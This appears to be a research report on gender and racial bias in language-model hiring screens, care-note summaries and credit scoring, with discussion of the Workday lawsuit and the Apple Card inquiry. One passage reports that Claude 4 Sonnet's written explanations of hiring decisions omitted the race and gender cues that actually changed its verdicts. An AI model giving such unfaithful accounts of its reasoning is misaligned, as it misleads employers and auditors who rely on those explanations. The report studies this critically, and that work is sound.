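Earlier studies had found that a simple instruction not to discriminate could remove most of a model's bias. Karvonen and Marks tested whether such an instruction still worked with prompts more like those an employer would write. They used eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 111 real résumés from information technology, changing the names to signal race and gender. Each prompt asked whether to interview the candidate and included one of four warnings against bias.

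When the prompts were short and simple, the warnings worked and the gaps were close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The same warnings no longer worked, and gaps in interview rates reached 12 percentage points. The gaps always favoured women over men and Black candidates over White ones, and were generally smaller between men and women than between races.

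Some of the descriptions came from Meta's careers page and included passages praising diversity. The gaps stayed about the same size when Karvonen and Marks deleted those passages, so the praise probably wasn't the cause.

Claude 4 Sonnet's explanations of its hiring decisions did not reveal its bias. In one scenario, it recommended interviews for Black candidates and for women 10 to 11 percentage points more often than for White candidates and men. Karvonen and Marks read its reasoning for the 63 résumés where changing the candidate's race or gender changed the decision, and found no mention of race or gender. The model recommended interviewing an IT specialist with a military background named Tamika Williams, calling her skills transferable, but rejected the same résumé under the name Todd Baker, partly for lack of experience at a modern technology company.

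Karvonen and Marks had more success editing the model's internal representation of gender, one of several possible remedies for bias. As a language model reads, it converts the text into lists of numbers called activations. Karvonen and Marks compared the average activations for men and for women in a separate set of invented scenarios. The difference between the averages gave them a direction, u, that corresponds to gender. They then changed each activation v as follows:

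v′ = v − (v · u − b) × u

The term v · u is the activation's position along the gender direction, and b is the midpoint between the men's and women's averages. If men average 1 and women average 3, the edit sets everyone's position to 2 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Karvonen and Marks made the same edit for race, at every layer of the model and for every piece of text.

Removing the information reduced the gaps in the four open models Karvonen and Marks edited to less than 2.5 percentage points, and usually to less than 1. This is good evidence that the models had relied on that information. The method also worked when the résumé signalled race only through membership of a college's alumni group, but Karvonen and Marks did not run a similar test for gender.

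The edit also lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points, depending on the model. With realistic prompts, it raised the share of candidates accepted by Gemma-3 12B, a small Google model, from 53.5% to 67%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't explain all of this 13.5-point rise, because closing a 12-point gap by raising men's rate to women's would increase the overall rate by only 6 points. To make the edit, an employer needs access to the model's internals, which users of commercial chat models don't usually have.

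### Why some tests favour men and others women

| Test | What the model had to do | Whom it favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | Match résumés to job descriptions | Men more often than women |
| *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* | Score one résumé | Women, slightly |
| Rozado | Score one CV | Women, by a negligible amount |
| Rozado | Choose between two CVs | Women, in 56.9% of choices |
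| Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi | Choose between equally qualified people for an advertised job | Men, especially for higher-paying jobs |
| Karvonen and Marks | Accept or reject, with a realistic prompt | Women, by 10 to 11 points in one scenario |
| *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* | Accept or reject | Women in ten models, men in one, neither in two |

Tuning is one likely reason for the difference. Developers tune chat models to give answers people find acceptable, and embedding models to place related texts close together. Rozado's 22 models included a chat version of Mistral-7B, which favoured women. All three of Wilson and Caliskan's embedding models came from the same model family, but they more often favoured men. These models probably learned from similar general text, so the cause is more likely to be the tuning or the task.

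*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* offers some support for this explanation. Models that favoured women more also tended to favour Black candidates more, as one would expect if the same tuning had produced both preferences. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model that favoured men, was also the only one that favoured White candidates. But a correlation across 13 models can't establish the cause, and a developer would have to test one model before and after tuning to do so.

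Newer models don't all lean further towards women. Claude 3 Haiku, from 2024, had a much larger gap than the more recent GPT-5.4-mini. Developers may have corrected an earlier overreaction, though comparing models from two companies is weak evidence for that.

The wording of the job description can matter too. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study set in Japan, cites research by Sivakaminathan and Musi, who found that job postings in male-dominated fields emphasised leadership and technical expertise, and that ChatGPT reproduced this gendered framing when it evaluated candidates. Rozado mentions a study by Lippens in which ChatGPT's gender bias appeared in jobs that were unusual for the candidate's gender. An average across many occupations could hide opposite biases in different jobs.

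Gender makes little difference in some tasks. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six open models by having each play a job seeker of a given race and gender and rate its interest in a job advertisement from 1 to 10. Within each racial group, men's and women's scores differed by at most 0.16 points. The test measured job seekers' simulated interest, so it doesn't show how the models would score candidates.

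An employer therefore can't safely predict the direction of bias from knowing which model it uses. It would have to run a paired test with its own prompt and type of vacancy, and repeat the test whenever either changed.

### Summaries of care notes

Care workers use language models to summarise long case records, which saves time but means that the model selects which details to keep. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) tested whether the summaries differ for men and women. Rickman took the care records of 617 older people from a London local authority and made a copy of each with the person's gender swapped. Two models from 2024, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, and two from 2019, BART and T5, summarised both versions. Rickman then compared the summaries' sentiment, vocabulary and themes.

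Llama 3's summaries did not differ by gender on any measure. BART and T5 showed some differences, and Gemma showed the largest. Gemma's summaries of men's records focused more on physical and mental health and used more direct language, while those of women's records more often played down their needs. Gemma and Llama 3 came out in the same year, so the age of the models doesn't explain these results.

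Rickman measured the wording of summaries, not the care that people received. But a summary can affect a decision, and small omissions can add up. A care worker who reads only the summary would have no way to notice them. Suppose someone has four care needs, and a council offers support if the summary mentions at least three. If the model mentions each of a man's needs with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, he goes without support about 5% of the time. If the probability is 80% for each of a woman's needs, she goes without support about 18% of the time.

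The care study also shows that generalising from hiring is risky. Most chat models in the résumé tests favoured women, but Gemma's summaries put women at a disadvantage. A model that slightly favours women as job candidates may still describe their health problems as less serious than men's.

*Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, found gender bias in 15 of the 16 studies that tested for it (93.7%). That figure doesn't measure how large the bias was. The studies also covered very different tasks. In one, GPT-3.5 wrote recommendation letters that described men as assertive and accomplished more often than women, which is only weak evidence of how a model would summarise a patient's record.

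### Screening software in use and *Mobley v. Workday*

Researchers can run paired tests on any model they can download or rent, but most commercial screening software is closed to them. Wilson and Caliskan wrote in 2024 that nobody outside the industry had audited such software for gender or racial bias. They mentioned one audit, done with a vendor's cooperation, that found no adverse impact, though its assumptions make the result hard to apply elsewhere. In *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (2025), they noted that few laws required audits of hiring systems.

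A lawsuit against Workday, a company that sells human-resources software, could produce better evidence. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's tools and was rejected every time, sometimes within hours, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

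The case originally concerned race, age and disability, but now also covers sex. In November 2025 Mobley asked to add three more plaintiffs and claims of sex discrimination, and the court found good cause for the late change, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin also ruled that the plaintiffs could use California's anti-discrimination law, because Workday allegedly ran the tools from its headquarters there.

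The judge has rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, so the case now depends on the claim of disparate impact. The plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its software on information about employers' existing workforces, which could lead the software to reproduce past preferences. Workday disputes this, saying in a statement quoted in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) that its technology "looks only at job qualifications". That would not rule out disparate impact, since a neutral measure of qualifications can still exclude more women than men.

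The plaintiffs challenge three features. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters. The first two do a similar job to Wilson and Caliskan's embedding models, but none of the experiments described above tested Workday's products.

Some of the most useful evidence may never become public. Strydom (2026) reports in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* that the court treated Workday's own bias tests of Candidate Skills Match as privileged because its lawyers had used the results to give legal advice. The court also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, which belong to the employers.

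As of November 2026, no court had decided whether the tools discriminate. In May 2025 the judge let people aged 40 and over join the age claim as a nationwide group. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) described this step as having a "low bar". More than 15,000 people have joined. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to bring their other claims, including sex discrimination, on behalf of much larger groups.

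Workday opposed that request on 10 November 2026 and asked the judge to break up the age group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The company argues that employers make the decisions and choose their own settings, and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

Workday points out that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on at least one of the features and nearly 500 that hadn't. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because most applications fail anyway. The plaintiffs cite testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. A better test would compare men's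 and women's selection rates at each employer before and after it turned on a feature.

### Loan decisions

There is much less evidence about language models that decide on loans. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) varied the race and gender of the people in invented scenarios, including credit decisions. An instruction not to discriminate removed most of the bias. Karvonen and Marks took part of their method from this study, but similar instructions failed when they made their hiring prompts more realistic, so a lender shouldn't assume that such instructions would work on real loan files.

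A lender that used a language model to approve or refuse loans would also lose an advantage of ordinary credit models, which learn from whether borrowers repaid. A language model's general training does not ensure that it will approve the people who would repay. The lender would have to check the model's decisions against its own records, which do not show whether the people it refused would have repaid.

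A paired test would be easier because the lender would not need to know any real applicant's gender. It could submit each application twice, changing only the name or title. If the application contained no name or other statement of gender, there would be nothing to swap, and the lender would first have to find out how much the financial data reveal about gender.

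## How much credit data reveal about gender

A credit file usually has a few dozen columns, far fewer than the words in a résumé or the pixels in a scan. One widely used public dataset covers 30,000 credit-card clients in Taiwan in 2005. Of its 23 columns, 18 record six months of repayment statuses, bills and payments. One month's bill usually resembles the next, so each extra month adds little information about gender. When Navya and colleagues predicted gender from these data, their highest AUC was 0.65, well below the results for résumés and chest X-rays.

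Some lenders also look at an applicant's bank transactions or online activity, and transactions reveal much more.

### Bank transactions, payments and web visits

In *Event sequence metric learning*, Babaev, Kireev and colleagues (2020) used a public dataset of 6.8 million bank transactions by 15,000 people, with gender recorded for 8,400 of them. Each entry gives only a date, an amount, a type such as "ATM cash deposit" and a code for the kind of merchant. They turned each person's history into nearly 1,000 summary figures, such as average spending on hotels. A standard model predicted gender from these figures with an AUC of 0.875, and their best neural network reached 0.888.

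Later methods have barely improved on this. *LATTE* (2025) reports an AUC of 0.900. *Beyond Isolated Clients* (Proshian, Severin and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.889, with 81% of people classified correctly, compared with 56% for always guessing the more common gender. A simple tally of each client's transactions in 184 categories gave 0.875 on its own, so most of the information seems to be in what people pay for, not in the order or timing of payments. It would take about 75 independent inputs with d = 0.2 to reach an AUC of 0.889, ten times as many as for the Taiwanese data.

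These results all come from the same 8,400 people, so they do not independently confirm one another. But *Embedding-Aware Feature Discovery* (Sakhno, Sergeev and colleagues, 2026) also reports predicting gender for a private bank's clients, in a dataset with millions of users. The score was about 0.90, which is probably also an AUC.

General-purpose language models can also pick up some of this information. Sakhno, Tomilov and colleagues (2026), in *Financial Transaction Retrieval and Contextual Evidence for Knowledge-Grounded Reasoning*, asked the open model gpt-oss-120b to predict gender from transactions without giving it any examples. The correlation between its answers and people's actual gender was 0.24, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With equal numbers of men and women and equal error rates for both, about 62% of its answers would be correct. A smaller model, Llama-3-8B, improved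 from 0.18 to 0.53, or about 77% correct under the same assumptions, after training on descriptions of clients' financial behaviour. A lender that gives a language model an applicant's bank statement therefore can't assume that deleting the name hides the applicant's gender.

For *Open Banking Foundational Model* (2025), Polleti, Santana and Fontes trained models on 10 million American and Canadian bank accounts. They tested the models on 19 tasks, including predicting gender, account balances and failed payments. They published only relative scores, to protect proprietary information, so the results don't show how accurately the models predicted gender. The models that used the text of each transaction did best, although they typically used fewer than 20 transactions per account.

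Payments between friends may reveal even more about gender. In *Predicting Gender and Political Affiliation Using Mobile Payment Data*, Stobaugh (2023) used the content of public transactions on Venmo, an American payment app, to predict users' gender with 91% accuracy. Venmo users describe payments in their own words, so these data are more like a résumé than a bank ledger.

There is less evidence about phones and other devices. Navya and colleagues cite research by Kelly and Mirpourian on how strongly a phone's hardware and network connection correlate with gendered differences in social and economic status, but they don't report how accurately gender can be predicted from either. Proshian and colleagues tried to predict gender from the website visits of 270,000 people whose gender they knew. Their models were right 59% of the time, compared with 51% for always guessing the more common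 gender. They tried only one family of models on this dataset because it was so large, and another kind might be more accurate.

| Data | Researchers | Published result for gender | Approximate AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website visits | Proshian and colleagues | 59% correct | 0.63 |
| Taiwanese credit-card data | Navya and colleagues | AUC of up to 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Résumés without obvious gender clues | Parasurama and Sedoc | AUC of 0.82 | 0.82 |
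| Bank transactions | Proshian and colleagues | AUC of 0.889 | 0.89 |
| Chest X-rays | Kim and colleagues | AUC of 0.942 | 0.94 |
| Venmo payments | Stobaugh | 91% correct | 0.97 |
| Retinal photographs | Poplin and colleagues | AUC of 0.97 | 0.97 |

The last column converts accuracies into AUCs by assuming normally distributed scores and equal numbers of men and women. The conversion works well for bank transactions, where an AUC of 0.889 implies an accuracy of 81%, the figure Proshian and colleagues observed.

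All these studies measured recovery. None of them tested whether a credit model would use the information about gender to judge borrowers.

### The audit of Taiwanese credit-card clients

Navya and colleagues tried to show that credit models rely on gender. They built twelve models to predict default, one for each combination of two model types, three ways of compensating for the small number of defaulters, and two sets of inputs. One set included age, education and marital status, and the other contained only financial columns. They then trained further models to predict each client's gender from the same inputs.

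The default models appeared fair by the usual measures. Selection-rate ratios were close to 1, reaching 0.99 in one model, and error rates were nearly equal for men and women. But Navya and colleagues conclude that the models "still harbor significant hidden bias" because gender could be inferred from the inputs.

The AUC for gender was higher when the inputs included age and marital status, so the financial columns alone gave less than the maximum of 0.65. Even 0.65 is weak. If the scores are normally distributed, the gap between women's and men's averages is

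d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(0.65) ≈ 0.54 standard deviations

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. About 60% of the clients are women, so someone who always guessed "woman" would be right 60% of the time. Someone who made the best possible use of scores with an AUC of 0.65 would be right about 63% of the time. That is a long way from reconstructing gender with "high fidelity", as Navya and colleagues describe it.

### What the audit's evidence supports

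The audit establishes only one of the four findings that people call gender bias, which is that gender can be recovered from credit data. It also tested for unequal outcomes and unequal errors and found little of either.

Those reassuring results depend on models whose usefulness is unclear. Hurlin and colleagues report that 22.1% of clients in these data defaulted, so a rule that predicts repayment for everyone is right 77.9% of the time. The audit's models were right 76% to 78% of the time. A lender that approved everyone would also pass the group tests, because men and women would have identical approval and error rates. The audit's models probably didn't approve everyone, since compensating for the shortage of defaulters makes a model flag more people and usually lowers accuracy somewhat. But accuracy alone can't show how well they identified defaulters. Hurlin and colleagues' models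 were somewhat more accurate on a cleaned version of the same data, at 78.3% to 81.4%.

The evidence for reliance comes from SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the inputs according to how much each one raised or lowered it. SHAP can show that a model uses credit limits heavily, but not whether it uses them because they indicate gender or because people with low limits default more often.

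Navya and colleagues found that credit limits and recent bills helped to predict both default and gender, and they conclude that gender leaks into the default score through these columns. But shared inputs don't show that one prediction affects the other, as Glocker and colleagues' example of colours and shapes illustrates. The overlap was also only partial. In all four finance-only models for which Navya and colleagues list SHAP values, the most recent repayment status mattered most for predicting default, with values of 0.13 to 0.29, compared with 0.02 to 0.11 for the credit limit. They don't list repayment status among the main financial clues to gender.

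They also compared men's and women's average SHAP values and found the largest difference for age (t = −6.976). They take this as a sign that the models assess men and women differently. But the averages can differ even if a model applies one rule to everyone. Suppose it lowers predicted risk by 0.1 percentage points for each year of age, and the women are two years younger on average. Women's average predicted risk will then be 0.2 points higher because of age, although a man and a woman of the same age get the same adjustment. If the calculation covered all 30,000 clients, this t-statistic corresponds to a difference of only about 0.08 standard deviations.

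Gender is more useful for predicting default if men and women default at different rates. Navya and colleagues don't report those rates. Hurlin and colleagues suggest that gender has no significant correlation with default in these data, but they infer this from their models' similar results for men and women. The public data file shows a modest difference, with 20.8% of women defaulting (3,763 of 18,112) compared with 24.2% of men (2,873 of 11,888).

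A small gap in default rates limits what a model can gain by guessing gender. Suppose the inputs contain no other useful information, and let w again be the chance that a client is a woman. The best prediction is then

predicted risk of default = 24.2% − 3.4% × w

If the inputs recover gender with an AUC of 0.65, w lies between about 0.38 and 0.80 for nine clients in ten. Their predicted risks would range only from 21.5% to 22.9%, and the clients whose data most resembled women's would get the best scores. A real model has other inputs, so it could use proxies in more complicated ways, but nothing in the audit shows that it harmed women.

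Navya and colleagues are still right that passing group tests on one dataset does not rule out reliance on gender or unequal errors. A model could refuse too many creditworthy young women and too few older ones, and the averages would not show it. Everyone in the data already had a credit card, so the tests do not cover women whom banks had turned away. The credit limit is a particular concern because, as Navya and colleagues point out, it reflects a client's past circumstances as well as current behaviour. If a bank had given women lower limits than equally reliable men, a model might wrongly treat those limits as a sign of risk.

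A better test of whether a model relies on gender would be to remove the gender signal from the columns, as Kim and colleagues did with X-rays, and measure how much the scores change.

### Predicting gender from loan applications

Hassani (2020), in *Societal biases reinforcement through machine learning*, tried to predict gender from 597 loan applications, 113 of them from women. The inputs included income, loan size, marital status, number of dependants and credit history. Hassani measured success with the F1 score:

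F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

When a model is used to identify women, precision is the share of people it labels as women who are women, and recall is the share of women it correctly labels.

| Data | F1 for gender | F1 for loan approval |
|---|---|---|
| Original applications | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| With added ratios, such as loan size to income | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| With synthetic records | 0.86 | 0.83 |
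| With both | 0.88 | 0.84 |

The F1 score of 0.33 on the original data is very poor, because labelling every applicant a woman would give 0.32 (19% precision and 100% recall).

The much higher scores come from adding synthetic records, which a program creates by blending similar real ones until the groups are about the same size. Blending adds no new information about real women, so a jump from 0.33 to 0.86 is suspicious. Hassani doesn't say whether the test set excluded the synthetic records. If it included them, the model may have been tested on blends of applications it was trained on. Having equal numbers of men and women in the test set would also raise the F1 for labelling everyone a woman from 0.32 to 0.67. The scores for loan approval also rose sharply, which suggests that the method caused much of the improvement. The result on the original data is a better guide to how much real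 applications reveal about gender.

Income was a weak proxy for most applicants' gender. Men's average monthly income was 27% higher than women's ($5,770 compared with $4,530), but a few men with very high incomes account for much of that difference. Men's median income was only 6% higher.

Hassani argues that if lenders' data can predict gender, social bias passes mechanically into credit scores, but being able to predict gender doesn't establish that. A better reason for concern is that a model trained on this dataset learns to predict whether the lender approved each loan, not whether the borrower repaid, so it could copy any prejudice in the lenders' decisions.

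### Testing credit models with and without gender

Hurlin and colleagues examined the models' decisions directly in a study published in *Management Science* in January 2026. They used a public dataset of 1,000 German consumer loans, 310 to women and 690 to men. About 35% of the women had defaulted, compared with 28% of the men. The researchers trained six types of model, each with and without gender as an input, then tested whether the results differed between men and women by more than chance would explain.

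To test for equal approval rates, they sorted borrowers into four groups: approved women, refused women, approved men and refused men. They compared the actual number in each group, O, with the number expected if decisions were unrelated to gender, E:

test statistic = sum of (O − E)² / E

They converted this statistic into a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if gender had no effect. They treated a p-value below 0.05 as evidence of unfairness. To compare false-negative rates, they ran the same test only on the borrowers who had repaid.

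| Model | Approval rates, with gender | Approval rates, without gender | False-negative rates, with gender | False-negative rates, without gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.0003 | 0.073 | 0.089 | 0.775 |
| Decision tree | 0.010 | 0.531 | 0.301 | 0.889 |
| Random forest | 0.035 | 0.121 | 0.780 | 0.780 |
| XGBoost | below 0.0001 | 0.097 | 0.0004 | 0.421 |
| Support vector machine | 0.004 | 0.291 | 0.168 | 0.518 |
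| Neural network | 0.004 | 0.007 | 0.655 | 0.660 |

All six models had significantly unequal approval rates when gender was included, but only the neural network did after gender was removed. Removing it should have made little difference if the other columns had been near-perfect proxies for gender. This is some evidence that most of the models could not reconstruct gender well enough to reproduce the gap.

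The sample is too small to prove that the gender-blind models were fair. If a lender approved about 80% of borrowers, a gap in approval rates of less than roughly five percentage points between 690 men and 310 women would usually be hard to distinguish from chance. Hurlin and colleagues also tested the German models on the same loans they had used for training, which can give misleading results.

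The dataset's record of gender is doubtful too. Its codes combine gender with marital status, and the list that Hurlin and colleagues print has three categories for men but only one for women, covering those who were divorced, separated or married. It would be odd for a lender to have no single female borrowers, so some borrowers' gender may be recorded wrongly. The German results are therefore more useful as a demonstration of the method than as evidence about lending.

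When Hurlin and colleagues changed the range of settings they searched for the gender-blind decision tree, the p-value for approval rates fell from 0.531 to 0.022, and that for false-negative rates fell from 0.889 to 0.010. Of the 891 combinations of ranges they then tried, 33 produced a reasonably accurate tree with significantly unequal approval rates. A lender could therefore make its model less fair by changing these ranges, without adding any new information about gender.

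### Tracing a gap to particular columns

To find out which columns produced the gap in the altered tree, Hurlin and colleagues gave every applicant the same value in one column and left everything else unchanged. They then recalculated the decisions and repeated the test. If the gap was no longer significant, they counted that column as a possible cause.

One study found six possible causes of the gender gap in approval rates: the length of the loan, its purpose, credit history, savings, the state of the applicant's current account, and whether the applicant had a telephone. The telephone column had only a weak association with gender and default. But setting it to "none" for everyone raised the p-value for the gap from 0.022 to 0.520, while the AUC for default fell only from 0.839 to 0.833. A decision tree can combine columns, so one that reveals little about gender by itself can still contribute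 to a gap.

The method can also mislead, because changing a column may alter how many people the lender approves. When Hurlin and colleagues gave everyone the same kind of credit history, the p-value rose to 0.521, but approvals also rose from 828 to 887. After they adjusted the cut-off to bring approvals down to 840, the p-value fell back to 0.021, which suggests that the apparent improvement had come largely from approving more people.

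Hurlin and colleagues repeated their tests on 25,983 of the Taiwanese clients, this time keeping a third of them out of the training data. Without gender among the inputs, four of the six models had no significant gap in approval rates. The exceptions were XGBoost (p = 0.022) and the neural network (p = 0.049). XGBoost also had significantly unequal false-negative rates (p = 0.045). But the test sample of 8,575 people was large enough to reveal small differences. Judging from that sample size and the p-value of 0.022, XGBoost's approval rates for men and women differed by only about 1.7 percentage points.

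The researchers identified credit history, bills, previous payments and the amount of credit as possible causes of this gap. Bills and credit limits were also the strongest financial clues to gender in Navya and colleagues' audit. This is consistent with proxies producing the gap but doesn't prove it. Giving everyone the same bill removes information about default as well as gender, so we can't tell from the test which was responsible.

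## What lending records show about women's outcomes

The German and Taiwanese datasets contain only people who already had credit, so tests on them can't show how a model treats the kinds of applicants lenders used to refuse. A lender's own records have the same gap, known as the selective labels problem. Because of it, a model can treat women unfairly even when it learns from repayment rather than a manager's opinion.

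### How past refusals distort the records

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women applied to a lender, and half of each group had a long credit history. The lender approved everyone with a long history. Among applicants with short histories, it approved the men and refused the women, although the women were better risks.

| | Men, long history | Women, long history | Men, short history | Women, short history |
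|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Would repay | 475 (95%) | 475 (95%) | 400 (80%) | 460 (92%) |
| Approved | 500 | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| Repayments on record | 475 | 475 | 400 | None |

The lender now trains a gender-blind model on these records and approves anyone with at least an 85% chance of repaying. All the borrowers with short histories were men, so the model gives every applicant with a short history an 80% chance. If the same people applied again, the lender would refuse 460 women who would have repaid. If it had also lent to women with short histories, the model would have put the chance at 86% (860 out of 1,000), and the lender would approve both men and women with short histories.

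A calibration check would not find this error, because the model's estimates match the records exactly. Adding gender to the model would not help either. The only women on record have long histories, and they repaid at the same rate as men with long histories, so the records contain no evidence that gender matters.

In the records, 95% of female borrowers repaid, compared with 87.5% of male borrowers. This gap could mean that women had to meet a stricter standard, but it can also arise when a lender treats everyone alike. Coots and colleagues give the example of a lender that knows each applicant's exact risk of default and lends to everyone whose risk is below 10%. If most of the women it approves have a risk of 2% and most of the men 8%, the men will default more often, even though both groups faced the same standard.

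### When a model replaces loan officers

A lender can fill the gap in its records by lending to everyone for a while. An Asian micro-lending platform did this for a month. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2021) used the results in *Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias* to study both the platform's staff and a model that might replace them. The loans averaged about $450 and lasted up to eight months. In normal operation, from January 2015 to September 2017, staff decided on 311,200 applications and approved 44%. They could see each applicant's gender and approved women more often than men.

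Hu and colleagues used equations to separate two reasons the staff favoured women. One was a belief that women were better risks, which staff revised once they saw how a particular borrower repaid. The other was a preference for women that stayed the same whatever the repayment record. The researchers then simulated how the staff would have judged the applicants from the month when everyone got a loan. Because they knew which of those applicants had repaid, they could compare approval rates for creditworthy men and women without the problem of selective labels.

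They also trained XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, to predict repayment using data on the loans the staff had approved. The table gives the approval rate for creditworthy women minus the rate for creditworthy men, in percentage points.

| | Staff | Model trained on the loans they approved |
|---|---|---|
| With both biases | 9.7 | 7.5 |
| Without the preference | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| Without the belief | 5.1 | 7.4 |
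| Without either | 2.5 | 5.6 |

The model favoured women somewhat less than the staff did. The comparison is rough because Hu and colleagues simulated the staff's decisions for the whole month but tested the model on a third of it. The model was trained on repayment rather than the staff's approvals, so the staff could influence it only by choosing which borrowers were in the data.

Removing both biases from the training data reduced the model's gap only from 7.5 points to 5.6, so most of the gap had some other cause. Women on the platform generally repaid better than men, which may be one cause. When one group has lower risk overall, its creditworthy members tend to have higher scores, so a larger share of them pass a cut-off that is the same for both groups.

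Information about individuals also reduced the gap. The staff's gap was 12.3 points for new applicants and 5.1 points for repeat applicants, who often had a repayment record.

Loan officers at a large bank in Peru seem to have treated women worse than men. In *Does Automatic Loan Approval Reduce Gender Bias in SME Lending?*, Arraiz, Bruhn and Ruiz-Ortega (2026) studied 1,883 small businesses that applied to the bank in 2012 and 2013, about half of them owned by women. Each owner took a test of personality, intelligence and integrity. Owners who scored above a threshold automatically got a loan offer, and their test score determined the amount. The others went to a loan officer, who visited the business, checked the owner's credit score and had more discretion over the amount.

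Arraiz and colleagues compared men and women who scored close to the threshold. Just below it, officers offered loans to women and men at the same rate, but women were 18% less likely to take out a loan, and their loans were 61% smaller, after adjustment for differences such as the size of the business. Just above the threshold, approval rates, loan sizes and acceptance of offers did not differ significantly between men and women. Default was no more common among people approved automatically.

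Arraiz and colleagues conclude that officers offered women worse terms. That is plausible, but they inferred it mainly from the loans applicants took out with any lender over the next six months, not from the offers. Only 304 applicants borrowed from the bank, so the study could have missed a moderate gap above the threshold. The scoring method may also explain the result. Its developers built it from tests of borrowers in Africa whose repayment they knew, so it was not based on past decisions by Peruvian loan officers.

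Other evidence fits the idea that human discretion can harm women. Arraiz and colleagues cite experiments that changed only the gender on a loan application, much like the paired tests of language models. Approval rates, loan amounts and demands for collateral differed by gender. They also cite Song and colleagues, who found that American banks approved more applications from both men and women after adopting algorithms from fintech (financial technology) companies. The increase may have been larger for women.

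However, automation does not always produce equal lending. In interviews for *Mindsets and Management* (2025), people at fintech companies reported making more and larger loans to men, but also observed that women were more likely to repay on time. Interviews are weaker evidence than loan records. Women in countries such as Kenya and India, where these lenders are popular, also tend to have lower and less regular incomes, which could justify smaller loans even to reliable borrowers.

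### The Apple Card investigation

The best-known complaint about gender bias in automated lending concerned the Apple Card, which Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs launched in August 2019. Goldman Sachs decided which applicants to approve and what credit limits to give them. That November, a technology entrepreneur wrote on Twitter that the bank had offered him a limit 20 times higher than his wife's. The couple filed joint tax returns and lived in a state where the law treats most of what spouses acquire as shared property. A co-founder of Apple replied that he had also received far better terms than his wife. Within days, the bank raised both women's limits to match their husbands'.

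The New York State Department of Financial Services examined data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants for the Apple Card, from the card's launch to the first complaints. It used regression analysis to estimate how far men's and women's results differed after adjusting for other factors. According to its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. The regulator also found no policy of giving women lower credit limits. When asked about the people who had complained to the regulator, the bank could explain each decision by factors such as credit scores, debts, income and missed payments.

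The regulator did criticise how the bank had treated its customers. American law required a lender to give reasons for refusing credit but not for setting a low limit, so people with surprisingly low limits had no explanation. An Apple Card agent couldn't give the entrepreneur one. Customers also had to wait six months to appeal, a rule the bank dropped after the complaints. Apple's website later explained what information the bank used, and the companies set up a programme to help refused applicants qualify.

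The regression is good evidence that the bank applied the same standards to men and women, but much weaker evidence that those standards measured women's risk accurately, because this kind of audit can miss a gender-blind model's errors about women as a group. The regulator's report doesn't give approval rates, average limits or repayment rates by gender, so outsiders can't calculate a selection-rate ratio or check whether the bank refused more creditworthy women than creditworthy men.

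### What a comparison of similar applicants can miss

Many people who complained about the Apple Card believed that spouses who shared their finances should get the same credit limit. The regulator found that these couples typically had different credit scores and often different credit files. In some cases only one spouse's name was on the mortgage, or one spouse had several cards and the other had just one. Lenders treat experience with several kinds of debt as a sign of reliability, but a wife who helps pay a mortgage in her husband's name doesn't get that benefit.

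Suppose a lender offers a limit of $20,000 to people with a mortgage on file and $5,000 to everyone else. If 60% of men and 40% of women have one on file, men's limits will average $14,000 and women's $11,000. A regression that adjusts for mortgages will find no gap, because men and women with the same mortgage status get the same limit. Judging whether the $3,000 difference is fair requires repayment data, to check whether people without a mortgage on file are riskier and whether that holds equally for women and men.

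Before Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in the 1970s, American lenders typically required women to find a male co-signer. The New York State Department of Financial Services argues in a report that income, assets and credit history still reflect past discrimination, so a lender that considers only these factors can lawfully perpetuate the effects of that discrimination. The department adds that lenders often test new models on old lending data, which may contain the same bias.

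Lee and Yang (2024) write that women have less contact with formal lenders and therefore "thinner" credit histories, so a traditional score may not exist for them or may be less reliable. Other data can help, but the results vary. *Gender-Differentiated Digital Credit Algorithms Using Machine Learning* reports that purchases through a delivery app predicted the creditworthiness of Mexican applicants with no credit history. Goldman Sachs used some applicants' past purchases of Apple devices, but stopped because the data did not make its decisions more accurate.

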